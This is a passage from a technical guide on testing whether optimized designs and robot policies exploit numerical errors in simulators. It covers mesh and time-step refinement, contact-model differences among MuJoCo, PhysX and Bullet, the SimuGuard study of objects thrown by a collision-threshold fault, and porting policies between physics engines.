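The tester re-checks such a design by keeping the layout fixed, splitting each element into 4, then 16, then 64 smaller ones of the same density, and recalculating the deflection each time. The edges of the squares can now bend near the corners, so the calculated stiffness drops. If the empty squares have no stiffness, the calculated stiffness of the design keeps falling towards zero, because in two-dimensional elasticity a force concentrated at a point produces unlimited deformation there. The stiffness of a control layout with bars several elements wide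 changes far less. Eight- or nine-node elements also reveal the problem, because their edges can curve.

Higher-order elements are less reliable for preventing checkerboards during the search. Sigmund and Petersson report that, with the density-power method, these elements work only if the power is small enough, below 2.29 in one example. At higher powers, grey areas become so weak that the search can still produce a checkerboard despite its lower calculated stiffness.

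When the whole search is repeated on a finer mesh, a different layout is no evidence that the coarse layout exploited an error. Adding more and smaller holes without changing the volume generally improves the score, and without further constraints there may be no best design for the searches to approach. Sigmund and Petersson show a standard beam problem solved with 600 elements and with 5,400, and the second search produced a much more detailed structure for this reason. Testers should also take the densities from the optimizer's raw output, because many commercial programs automatically smooth the final picture, which hides a checkerboard pattern without correcting the analysis behind it.

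A related fault, artificially stiff arrangements called QR-patterns, can form inside a single analysis element when the design grid is finer than the analysis grid. Using the coarser analysis grid makes the optimization roughly 3 times faster in two dimensions and 30 times faster in three. Gupta, van Keulen and Langelaar (2018), in *Design and analysis adaptivity in multi-resolution topology optimization*, suppress the patterns by raising the order of the elements where an indicator shows analysis error or QR-patterns. The re-check of a finished design should use analysis cells no larger than the design cells, and preferably smaller.

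### Keeping the controller and the task the same

With robot policies, changing the time step can accidentally change the task. Suppose the physics runs in steps of 4 milliseconds and the policy issues a command every five steps, or 50 times a second. If the tester halves the time step but still has the policy issue a command every five steps, it issues 100 commands a second. The policy may then fail because of the new rate, even if its original gait didn't exploit any numerical errors. To keep the original rate, the policy should issue a command every ten steps.

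Anything else that the program counts or applies per step needs the same treatment:

- Delays, episode lengths and rewards have to keep the same value in seconds of simulated time.
- A damping rule that multiplies velocity by 0.99 at each step leaves 8% of the velocity after one second with 4-millisecond steps, but 0.7% with 2-millisecond steps. The multiplier has to become the square root of 0.99.
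- Random forces drawn afresh at every step average out more when the steps are shorter. If the step is half as long, their standard deviation has to rise by a factor of √2 to disturb the robot's velocity equally.

Some simulators also set the time step automatically. In the soft-robot experiment with the vibrating few-celled bodies, the step depended on body size, so a tester would have to override it and run the winner and the control at the same known steps. In some engines, contact stiffness also depends on the step. The tester should then fix the stiffness explicitly, or the refined run will simulate different materials.

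*Exponential Integration for Efficient and Accurate Multi-Body Simulation with Stiff Viscoelastic Contacts* (2021) measures error in a way that separates the integration step from the controller period. The reference trajectory comes from the same simulator with a step of 1/64 of a millisecond. A run with a larger step starts from a state on that trajectory, continues for one controller period, and is then compared with the reference. The controller period is the same for every step size, so the errors are comparable.

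This measure helps diagnose a suspected exploit because it shows when in a gait the error arises. The tester can then check whether the body gains more energy at those moments than its motors supplied.

### Contact and chaotic motion

Contact often disrupts the regular decrease in error that Richardson extrapolation needs. A foot moving at 5 metres per second travels 2 centimetres in a 4-millisecond step, so the engine may not detect a collision until the foot is up to 2 centimetres past the surface, or may miss a thin wall entirely. The overshoot depends on when the steps fall relative to the impact, so a slightly smaller step can give a larger error.

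Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, used time steps of 1 and 5 milliseconds to simulate a ball dropped on a table. The difference in velocity between the two runs spiked sharply at the impact, but the difference in position did not. A score based on peak speed or force will therefore converge less cleanly under refinement than one based on distance travelled. Simulations with contact can still converge at a clean order. When they simulated a soft ball bouncing 11 times in ten seconds without energy loss, the energy error shrank at first order with one integration method and at second order with another.

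Some contact artifacts don't shrink at all with refinement. Kurtz and Castro explain that sliding bodies lift off in MuJoCo and in Drake's SAP contact solver, and that this lift-off grows with the sliding speed and the damping setting but is not removed by smaller time steps. A gait that benefits from this model-form error would keep its full advantage in every refined run.

CENIC uses an error tolerance instead of a fixed time step. It calculates each step in two ways, compares the resulting positions, and repeats the calculation with a smaller step if they differ by more than the tolerance. Re-checking a result therefore means tightening the tolerance rather than shortening the step. The comparison ignores velocities because including them would force tiny steps at every impact. A score based on impact speed therefore still needs its own check.

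A simulation can be inaccurate even when its positions look plausible. In one test, a gripper held a peg wedged between two fingers. A conventional variable-step integrator produced positions that looked right for some time, but the contact forces were noisy, and the gripper later dropped the peg. Plotting the contact forces would have revealed the problem earlier.

In chaotic motion, such as a tumbling robot or a turbulent flow, small differences grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every second, a first-order method with a step ten times smaller tracks the true path for only about one second longer. Comparing two trajectories moment by moment is then pointless, so the tester has to compare averages over many runs or a long time.

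Those averages contain sampling noise. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2 points with 100 runs at each step size. The last change in the worked example was 3 points, so an order calculated from such data would be mostly noise. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 1,800 runs at each step size.

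The formula can also give a small error estimate when the scores oscillate as the mesh becomes finer. In an example from the Journal of Fluids Engineering procedure, a velocity went from 6.09 to 5.96 and then to 6.00. Because the formula takes absolute values, it still returns an order of 1.51 and a GCI of 0.5%. A more cautious error band is three times the largest difference between any two scores, which is 6.4% here. In the same flow, the order calculated at single points ranged from 0.012 to 8.47, with an average of 1.49.

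*A procedure for the estimation of the numerical uncertainty of CFD calculations* (Eça and Hoekstra, 2014) handles scattered results by fitting several error formulas to results from a series of meshes by least squares and using the scatter around each fit to choose between them. If no formula fits, the tester should report the winner's lead over the control at every step size. A lead that stays roughly constant over three or four refinements is good evidence that the winner does not exploit discretization error, even without an observed order of convergence.

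### Metrics that do not converge

The measured quantity can depend on the mesh. In a standard elastic model, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite, so the highest calculated stress rises with every refinement and has no limit to extrapolate to. Averaging the stress over a small region can give a finite value but may introduce its own error.

Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, ran into this problem with power modules, which have a brittle ceramic layer between layers of copper. The surrogate-assisted search was meant to reduce warping, solder strain and the ceramic stress, which was averaged over the outermost 0.1 millimetres at a copper corner. Over a first series of meshes, the ceramic stress changed by −5.9% and then −2.9%. This looked reassuring, and Yeh initially assumed that the remaining error was the same for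 every design.

In a later check, re-running four designs with about 61,000 elements instead of 23,000 changed warping by at most 0.03% and solder strain by at most 4.8%. But the ceramic stress changed by between −15.9% and +15.1%, depending on the design.

Yeh traced the large changes to the averaging. The solver calculates stress at fixed fractions of each element's thickness, and the average includes only the points within 0.1 millimetres of the surface. Changing the mesh moves the points, so a whole layer can enter or leave the average at once. In one design the deepest included point moved from 0.076 to 0.092 millimetres, where the stress is lower, and the average fell by 15.9%. In another it moved from 0.099 to 0.066 millimetres and the average rose by 15.1%. In the two designs where the deepest point hardly moved, the stress changed by about 2%.

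The points' positions also depend on the thickness of the ceramic, which the search could vary. On the original mesh, the average reached a depth of 0.076 millimetres in a ceramic 0.25 millimetres thick, but only 0.034 millimetres in one 0.635 millimetres thick. A search for low stress could therefore gain by choosing a thickness that places the points deeper, much as the soft robots gained by shrinking. Yeh's results do not show that the search did this.

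Recalculating the metric from the stored stress field at slightly different averaging depths can reveal such a fault. A physical average changes smoothly with depth, but this one dropped from 20.9 to 16.9 megapascals between 0.09 and 0.10 millimetres. Using a consistent depth in every design removed the changes of opposite sign. Three of the four designs still differed between the meshes by 7.5% to 10.3%, and the fourth by 0.7%, so at this resolution one design's advantage over another of a few percent in ceramic stress could come entirely from the mesh.

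## Changing physical parameters and single solver settings

Testers also re-run the result with different values for the robot's assumed mass and friction and for the contact solver's iteration count and thresholds. An optimizer can exploit an error in any of these, and refinement does not change them.

Physical quantities and numerical settings are best varied in separate tests. The real system also has physical quantities such as mass, friction, geometry and operating speed, so a sound policy may depend on them. Numerical settings, such as the number of solver iterations or the distance at which the engine starts to generate contacts, exist only in the program. A sound policy should therefore score about the same with 10 solver iterations as with 32.

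Contact stiffness is a physical parameter if the tester takes it from measurements of the material, and a numerical setting if a developer chose it to keep the simulation stable.

### Choosing ranges for physical quantities

The range should cover what the real system could plausibly be, given measurement uncertainty, manufacturing tolerances and the conditions of use. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, explain how they chose ranges for training robot-arm policies in simulation. Their first steps also suit a re-check:

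1. Guess a range for each parameter from typical published values. Where the parameter is a multiplying factor, sample it on a logarithmic scale, so that halving and doubling are equally likely.
2. Write a simple fixed controller and run it several times on the real robot.
3. Run the same controller in the simulator with random parameter values, and adjust the ranges until the simulated movements vary about as much as the real ones.

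Valassakis and colleagues then allowed themselves to adjust the ranges again after seeing how the trained policies performed. A re-check should skip this step, because it would fit the checking simulator to the result.

Their simulators had between 31 and 67 parameters, depending on the task. Testing every combination of just three values for each of 31 parameters would take about 600 trillion runs, so testers draw random combinations and run the winner and the control on the same draws. Changing one parameter at a time can miss a fault that appears only when two are changed together, such as when mass and friction are both low. Varying parameters over any range does not cover faults in the engine's own code.

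### Sound designs that also drop

A sharp drop in this test shows that the result depends on the changed quantity. It does not show that the simulator was wrong, because a finely tuned design or policy can also score highly in a correct simulator.

The classic case is the airfoil, the cross-section of a wing. Drela, in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, warned that an optimizer with enough control over the shape will manipulate the flow at the smallest physically significant scales, and that the gains tend to appear only near the conditions the search evaluated. When a wing moves at just below the speed of sound, the air over its top can become supersonic and then slow abruptly in a shock wave, which causes drag. A search at a single speed can find a shape with no shock at that speed, but shocks return at slightly different speeds. Poole, Allen and Rendall, in *Objective Function and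 Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, describe such designs as highly localised and say that their losses at other conditions outweigh their gains.

The low drag at the design speed may be real. An airfoil like this fails a re-check at other speeds because the search never evaluated them. The usual remedy is to optimize for several conditions at once.

*Recursive Improvement of a Differentiable Scientific Software Ecosystem* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a quantum control problem, in which timed fields steer four coupled spins into a chosen state. The 15 initial designs had a fidelity (overlap with the target state) above 0.99999. In the three designs compared in detail, changing the coupling strength by up to 10% raised the worst error to between 10.2% and 15.8%. An independent calculation of the evolution agreed with the simulator, so a numerical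 artifact is unlikely. The size of the error also fits the physics. The pulses last four units of time when the coupling strength is one, so a 10% change shifts the accumulated phase by about 0.4 radians. The error grows roughly with the square of this shift, and 0.4 squared is 0.16.

Hou and colleagues then repeated the search with an objective that averaged the error over three coupling strengths. The worst error fell to between 0.020% and 0.090%, but the control fields were stronger and the fidelity at the intended coupling was slightly lower.

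Another of Hou and colleagues' designs, a layered shield that hides an object from heat-flow measurements, was sensitive to both the heating pattern and the grid. The first version was optimized for two heating patterns, and under a third it made the temperature disturbance 2.96 times as large as with no shield. After they added the third pattern to the search and trained on a finer grid, the disturbance under that pattern was 0.4% of the unshielded value on the grid used for the search, but 4.5% on a grid with cells a third as wide. Discretization error had therefore made the disturbance look about twelve times smaller than it was, though the revised shield still removed most of it.

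A simple formula shows when fine tuning matters. Near the value for which a design is tuned, its score often falls with the square of the deviation d:

score = peak − k × d²

If the loss is k times the square of the deviation, and the deviation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the average loss is k × σ². Suppose that a policy leads the control by 12 points at the assumed mass and loses 3 points when the mass is 1% off, while the control barely changes. If real robots vary in mass with a standard deviation of 2%, the average loss is 3 × 2² = 12 points, which erases the lead even though the simulator has no error.

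To distinguish fine tuning from an exploit of a numerical artifact, the tester can restore the original physical values and vary the numerical settings instead. A finely tuned but sound design should keep its score. The way the score falls as a physical parameter changes is a weaker clue. Fine tuning usually produces a smooth decline over a range of parameter values that the physics can explain, so if changing the mass by one part in a million alters the score, the cause is more likely to be numerical error or chaotic motion.

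### Random forces as a cheaper test

Valassakis and colleagues also tried a method with far fewer ranges to choose. They left the simulator's parameters fixed and added a random force to the arm's joints and the loose objects at every time step:

mass × acceleration = motor forces + contact forces + other modelled forces + random force

The random forces average zero, so the tester only has to choose how large they can be, which took 7 to 13 numbers instead of 31 to 67. Across three tasks on a real robot arm, policies trained with these forces performed at least as well as those trained with full parameter randomization. The comparison allowed only two rounds of adjustment after training, which favours a method that is easy to tune.

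Those experiments concern training, but random forces are also a quick first test of a finished policy. If a gait works only when a foot lands at one exact point within a time step, small random pushes should make it fail. They are less likely to expose an error that acts steadily in one direction. Sims's swimming creatures gained energy from the integrator at every twitch, so they would probably have stayed fast under such pushes. Random forces that average out also do not imitate a wrong mass, which acts in the same way at every step.

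### Choosing values for numerical settings

Moving some numerical settings in one direction makes the simulation more accurate. The tester can keep raising the number of solver iterations, or tightening the tolerance, until the control's score stops changing. Other settings, such as the distance at which contacts begin, don't converge in this way, so the tester can vary them as far as the engine accepts the value and the control still performs its task. MuJoCo, for example, rejects contact time constants shorter than two physics steps, and when Zhou and colleagues switched off that check, their test scene became unstable.

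If the winner's score drops sharply and the control's does not, the winner probably relied on a numerical artifact. If both drop, the new setting may have made the task harder or introduced a new fault. Recording a physical quantity such as speed, contact force or energy alongside the score can help distinguish these cases by showing how the change affected the motion.

### Wall sliding in a navigation simulator

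Some settings have a known correct value. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) studied agents that use camera images to steer a wheeled robot to a given point in an unfamiliar room. In the Habitat simulator, an agent that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Habitat also measured each movement as a straight line from start to end, even if that line cut through a wall. Agents trained there learned to take shortcuts by sliding along obstacles, which the real robot could not do. Smaller time steps would not have exposed this problem, because sliding is a rule of the simulator.

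Kadian and colleagues scanned a real room in three arrangements of obstacles, then ran nine agents in the scanned copy and on the robot. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours. With sliding on, nearly every agent almost always succeeded in simulation, and the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Turning sliding off raised the correlation to 0.844.

The table averages their scores for agents trained with and without sliding. The score combines success with how direct the route is, and a perfect score is 1.

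| Agents | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three trained with sliding | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Six trained without sliding | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With the six agents trained without sliding as controls, the other agents lead by 0.14 with sliding on and by 0.07 with it off. The retained gain is 0.52, close to the 0.44 that remained on the real robot. The controls also lost 0.13 points on average when sliding was turned off, even though they could not have learned to exploit it, so most of the raw drop came from the task becoming harder. The groups also differed in the motor noise used during training, so sliding may not explain the whole difference between them.

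The correlation of 0.844 is probably too high, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise using the same nine agents on which they measured the correlation. Even ignoring that selection, nine agents give a 95% interval from about 0.41 to 0.97. Deleting 5% of the triangles in the scanned room's geometry also lowered the correlation by 23%.

*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), a later navigation study, kept sliding disabled for the same reason. It notes that many physics simulators enable sliding by default, so testers should check for it even if nobody chose it.

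### Detecting and replaying thrown objects

Zhou and colleagues changed individual settings to find what caused the thrown cans described earlier. Their program, SimuGuard, attaches to a benchmark's evaluation script and records every physics step. Most of their evidence comes from RoboTwin, a benchmark that runs on PhysX, and LingBot-VA, a policy that predicts future video along with its actions.

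SimuGuard flags an object if it passes three filters:

1. It touched something within the last 40 milliseconds, moves faster than 0.5 metres per second, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 metres per second in one 4-millisecond step, which is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. It then travels at least 4 centimetres, either in free flight or while hitting its container violently.
2. Its peak speed is more than 1.5 times what it could have gained by falling.
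3. Its peak speed is at least 1.5 times that of any body through which the robot was pushing it.

On the can task, five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible. The detector did much worse on two benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where a reviewer found that only 26% and 30% of the flags were real artifacts. Many false flags came from a rack sliding on a table or from objects dropping at the start of an episode. The same reviewer found one missed artifact in 200 unflagged episodes, so the detector is useful for choosing which episodes a person should watch, but not for correcting scores by itself.

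The depth and growth of the reported overlap help separate real flags from false ones. On RoboDojo, only 8 of 62 checked flags with an overlap under 3 millimetres were real, compared with 15 of 18 where the overlap had grown faster than the two bodies moved. For example, two solid objects cannot sink 20 millimetres into each other in one step if neither moved more than 1 millimetre.

SimuGuard then replays the episode by rebuilding the scene from its seed and applying the recorded motor commands from the first step. Replays that start from a saved state halfway through drift from the recorded path by millimetres or centimetres, because PhysX cannot fully restore its contact data. In MuJoCo, all 400 replays on the LIBERO benchmark matched the recordings exactly when SimuGuard also restored the solver's starting guess at each step, but none of 33 matched without it.

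### Changing one setting just before the fault

An exact replay lets the tester change one setting and attribute any new outcome to that change, but the timing of the change matters. When Zhou and colleagues changed a setting from the first physics step, failures in which no object had been thrown also became successes, so the results did not identify the cause. They therefore made each change 0.1 seconds before the first ejection and kept everything earlier identical.

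LingBot-VA had 37 episodes of the can task with an ejection, 21 of which failed. The changes had these effects:

| Change | Failures that then passed | Median peak speed of the can (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps removed at no more than 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 of 21 | 3.72 |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 |

The number of rescued failures alone would be misleading. Making the can heavier and increasing the number of iterations each rescued more than half of the failures, but the can still flew out at high speed in many episodes. Almost any disturbance can change where the can lands once it is in the air. In another test with unchanged physics, Zhou and colleagues let the policy take over from the recording one second before the ejection, and 10 of the 21 failures passed. A rescue rate should therefore be compared with the rate from a run in which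 the tester changes nothing. The can's speed is better evidence, and only the limit on overlap removal kept it low.

Varying one setting over several values also helps identify the source of an error. PhysX generates contacts between two shapes when they are closer than the sum of their contact offsets, which RoboTwin sets to 10 millimetres each. Reducing the offsets for the can and the basket lowered the number of episodes with an ejection from 37 to 13 at 5 millimetres, 4 at 1 millimetre and 3 at half a millimetre. This suggested that contact generation was causing the ejections.

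### The collision threshold

To find the distance between two convex pieces, PhysX repeatedly builds small triangles from points on them. If a triangle is so thin or small that rounding errors would dominate, the engine discards it and continues with one of its edges. Version 5.3.1 discards a triangle when the square of the cross product of two of its edges is at most 2⁻²³, with lengths in metres. A right triangle with two 1.8-centimetre sides falls below that limit, although it is neither thin nor tiny. The pieces of a basket wall are about that size.

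Once the engine discards a valid triangle, the search can stop at points that are not the closest. PhysX may then choose the wrong face of the wall and add the wall's thickness to the gap, which produces the false overlap.

Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code outside the simulator on recorded positions. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. When they changed the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, the value in version 5.4.0, all 20 disappeared, while four real contacts kept their depth. Inside the simulator, the same change reduced the number of scripted can-task demonstrations with an ejection from 18 of 60 to 1 of 60.

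They also tested what an engine does once an overlap exists. They placed the can at rest in 300 overlapping positions inside the basket, without a robot, and counted it as thrown if it reached 1 metre per second and moved at least 4 centimetres:

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, benchmark settings | 91% | 8.77 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 |
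| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 |
| PhysX, overlap removal at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 |
| PhysX, overlap removal at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 |

More solver iterations nearly doubled the exit speed in PhysX, so a supposedly more accurate setting can make an artifact worse. The comparison with MuJoCo also depends on the time constant with which MuJoCo gradually removes an overlap. Shortening it from 20 to 8 milliseconds raised the share of thrown cans from 5% to 42%. Someone who ran only the default settings might attribute the whole difference to the choice of engine.

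The stress test starts from real overlaps, so it measures the response to an overlap, not the false contact that creates one. PhysX can also throw objects without the threshold fault. In a standard test scene, a heavy cube landed on a light one, and with either threshold the light cube shot out at 63 metres per second.

### Effect on the benchmark scores

Zhou and colleagues replayed all 59 LingBot-VA episodes with an ejection on the five container tasks. This time they limited overlap removal only for the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the first ejection to 0.2 seconds after it. On replay, 21 of the 40 original failures succeeded and 10 of the 19 original successes failed, so the fault had also helped some episodes succeed. The success rate rose from 83.1% (216 of 260 episodes) to 87.3% (227 of 260). Applying the same short limit to 133 episodes without an ejection changed no outcomes.

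The estimate depends on how long the change lasts. When the limit applied to every object until the end of the episode, 32 of the 40 failures passed, but some may have passed because the limit affected later contacts unrelated to the first ejection. The recorded commands are also not adjusted for a can that now stays in the basket.

The repaired engine is therefore the better test of the policy, which can choose new actions there. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes with the smaller threshold, compared with 89 of 100 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an ejection fell from 12 to 0. Of the 83 starting conditions that both sets shared, 8 led to success only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. A larger test with another policy, HyVLA, is more convincing, with success in 196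 of 200 episodes in the repaired engine and 179 of 200 in the released one. On 39 other tasks, the repair barely changed LingBot-VA's score, which went from 721 to 719 successes out of 780.

The repair also brought the ranking of five policies closer to their ranking on a real robot, raising the rank correlation from 0.40 to 0.97. Several policies were only one or two successes apart, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

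### When the fix changes the task

Limiting overlap removal for a whole episode also affected ordinary handling. With the limit always on, LingBot-VA improved from 67 to 81 successes in 90 episodes of the can task. On a task of placing other objects in a basket, it fell from 18 to 10 of 20, and HyVLA fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22. The limit applies to every contact, including the one between the gripper's fingers and the object, which may explain the losses. A tester who ran only the can task could have mistaken the limit for a clean repair, and one who ran only the basket task could have mistaken the lower scores for exposed exploits.

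A higher score does not show the cause either. Making the can ten times heavier for the whole episode raised LingBot-VA's result to 86 of 90, a larger gain than the limit produced, even though the stress test showed that PhysX throws heavy cans almost as often as light ones.

Zhou and colleagues examined finished policies and did not test whether training had rewarded ejections, so they did not show that any policy had learned to exploit the artifact. Their counts suggest that training had not rewarded ejections, at least for LingBot-VA. On the five container tasks, it succeeded in 32% of episodes with an ejection and 98% of those without one, so optimizing for success would probably have discouraged ejections. On the can task, 41% of its episodes contained an ejection, compared with 30% of the scripted demonstrations, which no search had optimized. However, the starting conditions differed,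 and with 90 and 60 episodes the gap could be chance. To show that a policy had learned to exploit the artifact, a tester would need to find that ejections became more common during training and raised the score when they occurred.

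## Running a robot policy in a second physics engine

A second engine replaces the contact equations, the solver and usually the integrator at once, so it can expose faults in parts of the simulation that nobody thought to vary. However, a policy can also fail because the tester connected it to the new engine incorrectly.

### How MuJoCo, PhysX and Bullet treat contact

Three rules describe hard contact between rigid bodies. Surfaces can push each other apart only while they touch, and they never pull on each other. Friction can't exceed the friction coefficient μ times the normal force, the force pressing the surfaces together. When a contact slides, friction acts directly against the motion. Different physics engines relax different rules to save computing time.

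PhysX limits friction with a pyramid instead of a round cone. The usual four-sided version applies the limit separately to two perpendicular directions along the ground, so friction along the diagonal can exceed the correct limit by up to 41%. *Contact Models in Robotics* explains that sliding friction is biased towards the pyramid's corners, so a policy could gain grip by pushing off diagonally. If the pyramid's axes are fixed to the world, a tester can check for this without a second engine by rotating the robot's starting direction by 45 degrees on flat ground. The real physics is the same in every direction, so the score should not change.

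MuJoCo keeps the round limit but lets a sliding contact push across a small gap, which causes the lift-off described earlier. In the basic form of its equations:

gap = time step × μ × sliding speed

The gap is 6.4 millimetres for a foot sliding at 2 metres per second with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 4-millisecond time steps. MuJoCo also softens its contacts, so some lift-off remains at any step size and bodies can sink into each other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a drop test in which the humanoid Atlas sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above it in Dojo, an engine with hard contacts.

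Bullet adjusts one contact force at a time while holding the others fixed, then repeats the round. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) points out that it may stop after a set number of rounds, before reaching a solution, and rely on a spring-like correction to separate the bodies. This method can also leave internal forces that squeeze or stretch an object without moving it. PhysX uses a related solver. Bullet's friction limit depends on the version. *Contact Models in Robotics* groups Bullet with the engines that use a friction pyramid, while *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) reports that recent versions use a round friction cone, so testers should record the version number.

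These differences make the test informative. A gait that relies on extra diagonal grip in PhysX should lose it in MuJoCo, and one that glides above the ground in MuJoCo should lose that advantage in PhysX. Other parts of the simulation stay the same, and Acosta and colleagues assume that motion without contact is identical across the engines they compare.

Two simulators may also share an engine. NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are both built on PhysX, as *ComFree-Sim* (2026) notes. Conversely, one engine can behave very differently under different settings, as MuJoCo did in SimuGuard's stress test when the contact time constant changed.

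### Comparing engines with each other and with recorded impacts

No engine is an obvious reference for checking the others. Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX in 2015. According to *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, MuJoCo did best on the robotics tasks, the gaming engines did best on the gaming tasks, and no engine was clearly best overall. Todorov developed MuJoCo, so independent comparisons with real measurements are more convincing.

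Acosta and colleagues made such a comparison with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10-centimetre acrylic cube onto a wooden table. For each engine, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the recorded paths:

| Engine | Best-fitting friction coefficient | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
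| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 | 21.7 |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 | 16.5 |

A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, which none of the engines matched. Drake and Bullet were about equally accurate, but Bullet needed a coefficient more than three times as high. The same coefficient can therefore produce different behaviour in different engines.

All three engines did badly on some of the same tosses, often those where an edge or corner struck the table with friction. So agreement between two engines is only weak evidence that they are right about such impacts.

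Acosta and colleagues also compared simulations in Drake and MuJoCo against 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Over the 50 milliseconds around landing, both engines reproduced the main motion well across a wide range of contact parameters. The friction coefficient mattered little because Cassie's feet did not slip, unlike the cube, which slid a lot. A tester therefore needs to match friction most carefully for policies that involve sliding or pivoting.

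### Porting the robot and the policy

It's best to port in the order below, because an error in an early step can look like a physical difference in a later one.

1. **Joint order.** Isaac Lab's *Sim-to-Sim Policy Transfer*, a guide from NVIDIA's robot-learning framework, warns that engines may read the same robot file but number its joints differently. Match the joints by name, and reorder both the policy's observations and its commands. If the observations include the previous command, reorder that too.
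2. **Units, signs and thresholds.** Check degrees against radians, the direction of reported forces and the scaling of commands. Also check fixed thresholds in the scoring code. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PhySA*, moved a reward from a generic humanoid to the Unitree G1, a smaller robot. The reward included a bonus for keeping the body above 1.1 metres, but the G1 stands at 0.793 metres, so it could never earn the bonus.
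3. **Actuator gains.** A joint motor typically applies a torque proportional to the distance from its target angle, minus a damping term. Hang the robot in the air in both engines, send one joint a sudden command and compare the responses. Check that both engines include the inertia of motors and gearboxes, which Acosta and colleagues found Bullet did not support natively.
4. **Control rate.** Keep the number of commands per simulated second the same, whatever the physics step.
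5. **Collision shapes.** Use the same simplified shapes in both engines. If the second engine needs simpler ones, run them in the source simulator first to see whether they change the score.
6. **Contact parameters.** Fit friction and stiffness in each engine to the same recorded motion. If there is no recording, test a range of values.
7. **Open-loop trajectories.** Start both engines in the same state and play back the same motor torques without the policy. In the air, the motions should nearly coincide. On the ground, compare short stretches, because small differences grow after impact.
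8. **A control policy.** Run a simple controller, such as one that stands or walks slowly, through the same interface. Then run the policy under test.

Changes that get a policy working in a second engine can also narrow what the test covers. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026) describes moving a mug-grasping policy from PhysX to Newton, another physics engine. For stable contact, the Newton test simplified the shapes of the finger pads and mug handle, and it standardized the lift after the grasp. The test therefore covered how the policy approached and gripped the mug, but it could not have exposed a policy that relied on a PhysX fault to keep hold of the mug during the lift.

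### A walking policy that needed new gains

*Towards Effective Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer via Sim-to-Sim Transfer on Quadruped Robots* shows how hard it can be to interpret a successful port. A policy for ANYmal-C, a four-legged robot, was trained for about 11 minutes in Isaac Lab with PhysX, then run in MuJoCo. The port matched the joint order and ran the physics at 200 steps a second, while the policy issued 50 commands a second.

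With those steps done, the robot was still unstable in MuJoCo. Two further changes made it walk. The joint stiffness rose from 40 to 100, and a filter smoothed the policy's commands:

new command = 0.2 × policy output + 0.8 × previous command

After a sudden change in the policy's output, this filter takes about 60 milliseconds to cover half the distance to the new target. The robot then walked for 25 seconds in both engines, and the root-mean-square difference between its paths was about 0.41 metres in one horizontal direction and 0.46 metres in the other. Joint angles differed by 0.07 to 0.40 radians, depending on the joint. Peak force under the right front foot was about 400 newtons in Isaac Lab and 275 in MuJoCo.

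The study concludes that the policy transfers stably without retraining, but the policy walked in MuJoCo only with a stiffer motor and a filter. The initial failure does not show that the policy exploited numerical errors either, because the two engines may apply motor torques differently. Running the policy with the stiffer motor and filter in Isaac Lab too would have made the comparison fairer. Testing a second controller through the same interface would have shown whether the instability was specific to this policy.

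The front feet also bore unequal peak loads, higher under the right foot in Isaac Lab (400 newtons against 340) and under the left foot in MuJoCo (300 against 275). This reversal could be due to differences between the two robot models, which came from different sources, or to the engines' contact calculations.

### PolySim's test across four simulators

Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, measured much larger failures. They trained policies for the Unitree G1 to imitate 14 recorded human motions of varying difficulty. An attempt failed if the average position error of the body exceeded half a metre at any point. Their software aligned friction, motor gains, gravity, time steps and the robot description across the simulators as far as possible. The table gives the success rates of policies trained in one simulator, without randomized parameters:

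| Trained in | Tested in Isaac Gym | Tested in Isaac Sim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.229 | 0.500 |
| Isaac Sim | 0.143 | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.036 |
| Genesis | 0.043 | 0.721 | 1.000 | 0.121 |

These rates all match whole numbers of successes out of 140, the total that ten attempts at each motion would give. If each rate is out of 140, the Isaac Sim policies succeeded 134 times in Isaac Sim and 5 times in MuJoCo.

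The falls between Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim are the most surprising, because both use PhysX. Isaac Sim policies did better in Genesis than in Isaac Gym, so a different family of contact equations can't be the only cause. Differences in PhysX version, solver settings or motor models could also contribute, and the policies may tolerate very little change of any kind.

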